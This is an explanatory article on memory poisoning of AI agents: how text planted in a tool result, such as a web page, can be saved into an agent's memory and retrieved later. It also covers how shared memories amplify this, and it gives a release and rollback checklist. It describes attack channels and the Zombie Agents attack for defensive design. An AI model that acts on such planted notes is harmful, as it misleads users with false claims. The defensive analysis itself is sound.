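Before each session t, the retrieval software ρ searches the existing memory Mₜ₋₁ for notes relevant to the user's request xₜ and adds them to the context as cₜ. After the session, the software U combines Mₜ₋₁ with τₜ, the full record of the session, to produce the new memory Mₜ.

The attacker in this benchmark can only alter something a tool returns during one session, such as the text of a web page, and can't change the user's requests, the agent's instructions or the memory software. The altered text becomes part of τₜ, U may save some of it, and ρ may bring it back weeks later, after the page is gone. If a travel agent's memory software saves a planted note that a hotel has closed, the agent may steer its user away from that hotel on every later trip.

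*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identified four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory and nine weaknesses that let attackers exploit them. Agents that saved and retrieved notes more readily were easier to manipulate. Existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks, perhaps because a planted note looks like the agent's own work when it is retrieved. This is a problem for designers, because an agent that saves very little gets little benefit from having a memory.

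Some of the published attacks are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack called Zombie Agents worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it. The paper also found little work on defences. One existing system selects what an agent remembers based only on usefulness, and a false note can look very useful.

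A planted note can affect many more people when users share a memory. Suppose a firm gives each of its 1,000 employees an agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of reading a malicious page and saving its false claim. With private memories, about ten employees would have the claim in their agent's memory. With one memory for the whole firm, the claim is almost certain to be saved, because the chance that no agent saves it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. It can then reach any employee who asks about the subject.

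People can edit some shared memories directly. Gemini's Canvas feature lets users build small apps, and Google warns that anyone with an app's public link can view and change its saved data. This is convenient for a shared shopping list, but if an app uses the data to advise its users, its creator should restrict who can change it or review changes before they take effect, as Pandorabots did.

### A release checklist

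The same precautions apply to a new set of weights, a new set of instructions and a batch of additions to a shared memory.

1. Put the same fixed questions to every candidate version. Staff should write them without using data from the users being tested, and should concentrate on subjects where a false answer would do the most harm. If a manipulator picks one of 10,000 subjects at random and the test covers 500, it has a 5% chance of including the right one. The test should contain some measure that training does not reward, because users' approval was a poor guide before the GPT-4o rollback. It should also run with the live memory and search attached.

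2. Release to a few people first and expand in stages. If a fault appears in none of n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). A clean pilot with 2,000 people could therefore miss a fault that affects one person in 667, which would be about 1,230 of Lee Luda's 820,000 users. Scatter Lab could have stopped at 20,000 and 200,000 people on the way. Because publicity can bring hostile users later, the operator also needs a quick way to shrink the audience again.

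3. Limit how much each update can change, and measure the total as well. If Cursor allowed the rate of edits to fall by 1% per release and shipped every five hours, the rate could drop by about 76% in a month without any release breaking the limit. Comparing each candidate with a version from several months ago, as well as with the last one, would catch this. For a shared memory, the operator can limit how many people see a new entry before somebody approves it.

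4. Keep complete old versions, including the weights, instructions, code and memory, with a record of which data went into each. At one release every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for two days began nine or ten versions ago, and staff have to know which version was the last good one.

5. Practise the rollback before it is needed. One employee chooses an old version at random, another restores it on a test copy of the service, and a third times the work. An operator should know in advance whether its rollback would take ten minutes or, like OpenAI's, about a day. The drill should include a harmless invented fact in the shared memory, which staff delete and then ask about from a new account.
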